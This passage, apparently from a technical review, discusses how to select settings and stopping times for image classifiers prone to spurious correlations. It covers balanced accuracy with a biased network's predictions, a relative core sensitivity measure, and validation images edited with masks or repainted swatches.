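Tsirigotis and colleagues choose settings and stopping times without group labels, using validation data from the same distribution as the training data. Their method already trains a biased network, a linear classifier on self-supervised features, and they use its predictions in place of the unknown spurious values. Each group then contains the examples with the same true label and the same prediction from the biased network, and they select by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on these groups.

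With some counterexamples, this works well in principle. Take 1,000 validation images with two equally common labels and a spurious feature that matches the label in 95 percent of them. A network that follows the spurious feature puts 475 images of each label in the group where the guess is right and 25 in the group where it is wrong. Now compare two classifiers, one that uses only the spurious feature and one that uses the core feature and is right on 95 percent of every group:

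| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy, 95% match | Balanced accuracy, 95% match | Balanced accuracy, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 95 | 50 | 100 |
| Core feature only | 95 | 95 | 95 |

When the spurious feature doesn't always match the label, balanced accuracy clearly favours the correct classifier over the spurious one, while ordinary accuracy can't separate them. But if the match is perfect, the biased network is right on every image, so the two groups meant for its wrong guesses are empty. Balanced accuracy then averages only the two remaining groups, where the spurious classifier makes no mistakes, and so favours the spurious classifier.

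For training, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the biased network's probabilities instead of its final answers to estimate how often each label goes with each guess. Doing the same for validation wouldn't help. Every image would have a small share in every group, so no group would be empty, but the accuracy in each group would still be a weighted average over images that the spurious classifier gets right. No weighting of accuracy on perfectly confounded images can rank the core feature above the spurious one, for the same reason that reweighting the training loss fails.

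Their robot-arm photographs are an intermediate case because the validation set contains only the pairs of shape and colour that occur in training. Balancing can expose a network that uses colour alone, but not one that uses colour to narrow down the possible shapes, since that rule is right on every validation photograph.

Choosing the settings for self-supervised pretraining, an earlier step, has the same weakness. Tsirigotis and colleagues choose them by the ordinary validation accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features. If colour determined the label, this accuracy would be high whenever the classifier could easily predict colour from the features, whether or not they also contained shape.

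### Editing the validation images

A mask can help to choose settings as well as to train. Heo and colleagues report one measure of this kind for their ImageNet photographs, called relative core sensitivity. Let A be the accuracy when noise covers the irrelevant region and B the accuracy when noise covers the rest of the image. With m as the average of A and B, written as fractions, the measure is

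100 · (A − B) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

The score is the gap between A and B as a percentage of the largest gap they could have with the same average. For A = 0.9 and B = 0.6, the gap is 0.3, the average is 0.75 and the largest possible gap is 0.5, so the score is 60. The scores on the photographs were 47.9 for ordinary training, 52.5 for the gradient penalty, 58.7 for worst-case changes and 65.0 for the last two combined.

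On confounded decoy digits, this measure could distinguish networks that have the same validation accuracy. With strong enough noise, a network that uses only the digit would have a high A and a low B, while one that uses only the swatch would have a low A, a high B and a negative score.

The noise has to destroy the spurious feature, however. Heo and colleagues use independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each pixel. Averaging over the 16 pixels of a swatch reduces the standard deviation to 0.06, while neighbouring shades are 0.10 apart. A network that averages the swatch would still identify the right shade about 60 percent of the time, so A would look respectable even if the network did not use the digit.

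Repainting the whole swatch in the shade of another digit is a stricter test. A network that uses only the swatch gets every validation image wrong, one that always gives the same answer gets about 10 percent right, and one that recognizes the digit itself keeps its accuracy. Accuracy on the repainted images therefore ranks all three correctly, and it can also be used to choose when to stop training and to compare methods. For the skin lesions, the equivalent test would be to paste patches beside malignant lesions in the validation photographs. Removing patches from photographs of benign lesions, as Heo and colleagues did, shows whether a network relies on the patch to recognize a benign lesion, but not whether a patch would make it miss a cancer.

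These tests rely on a person to draw the mask or make the edit, so that person's mistakes affect the results. If the mask misses half of the swatch, a network that uses the missed half does as well on the edited validation images as one that uses the digit, and probably a little better.
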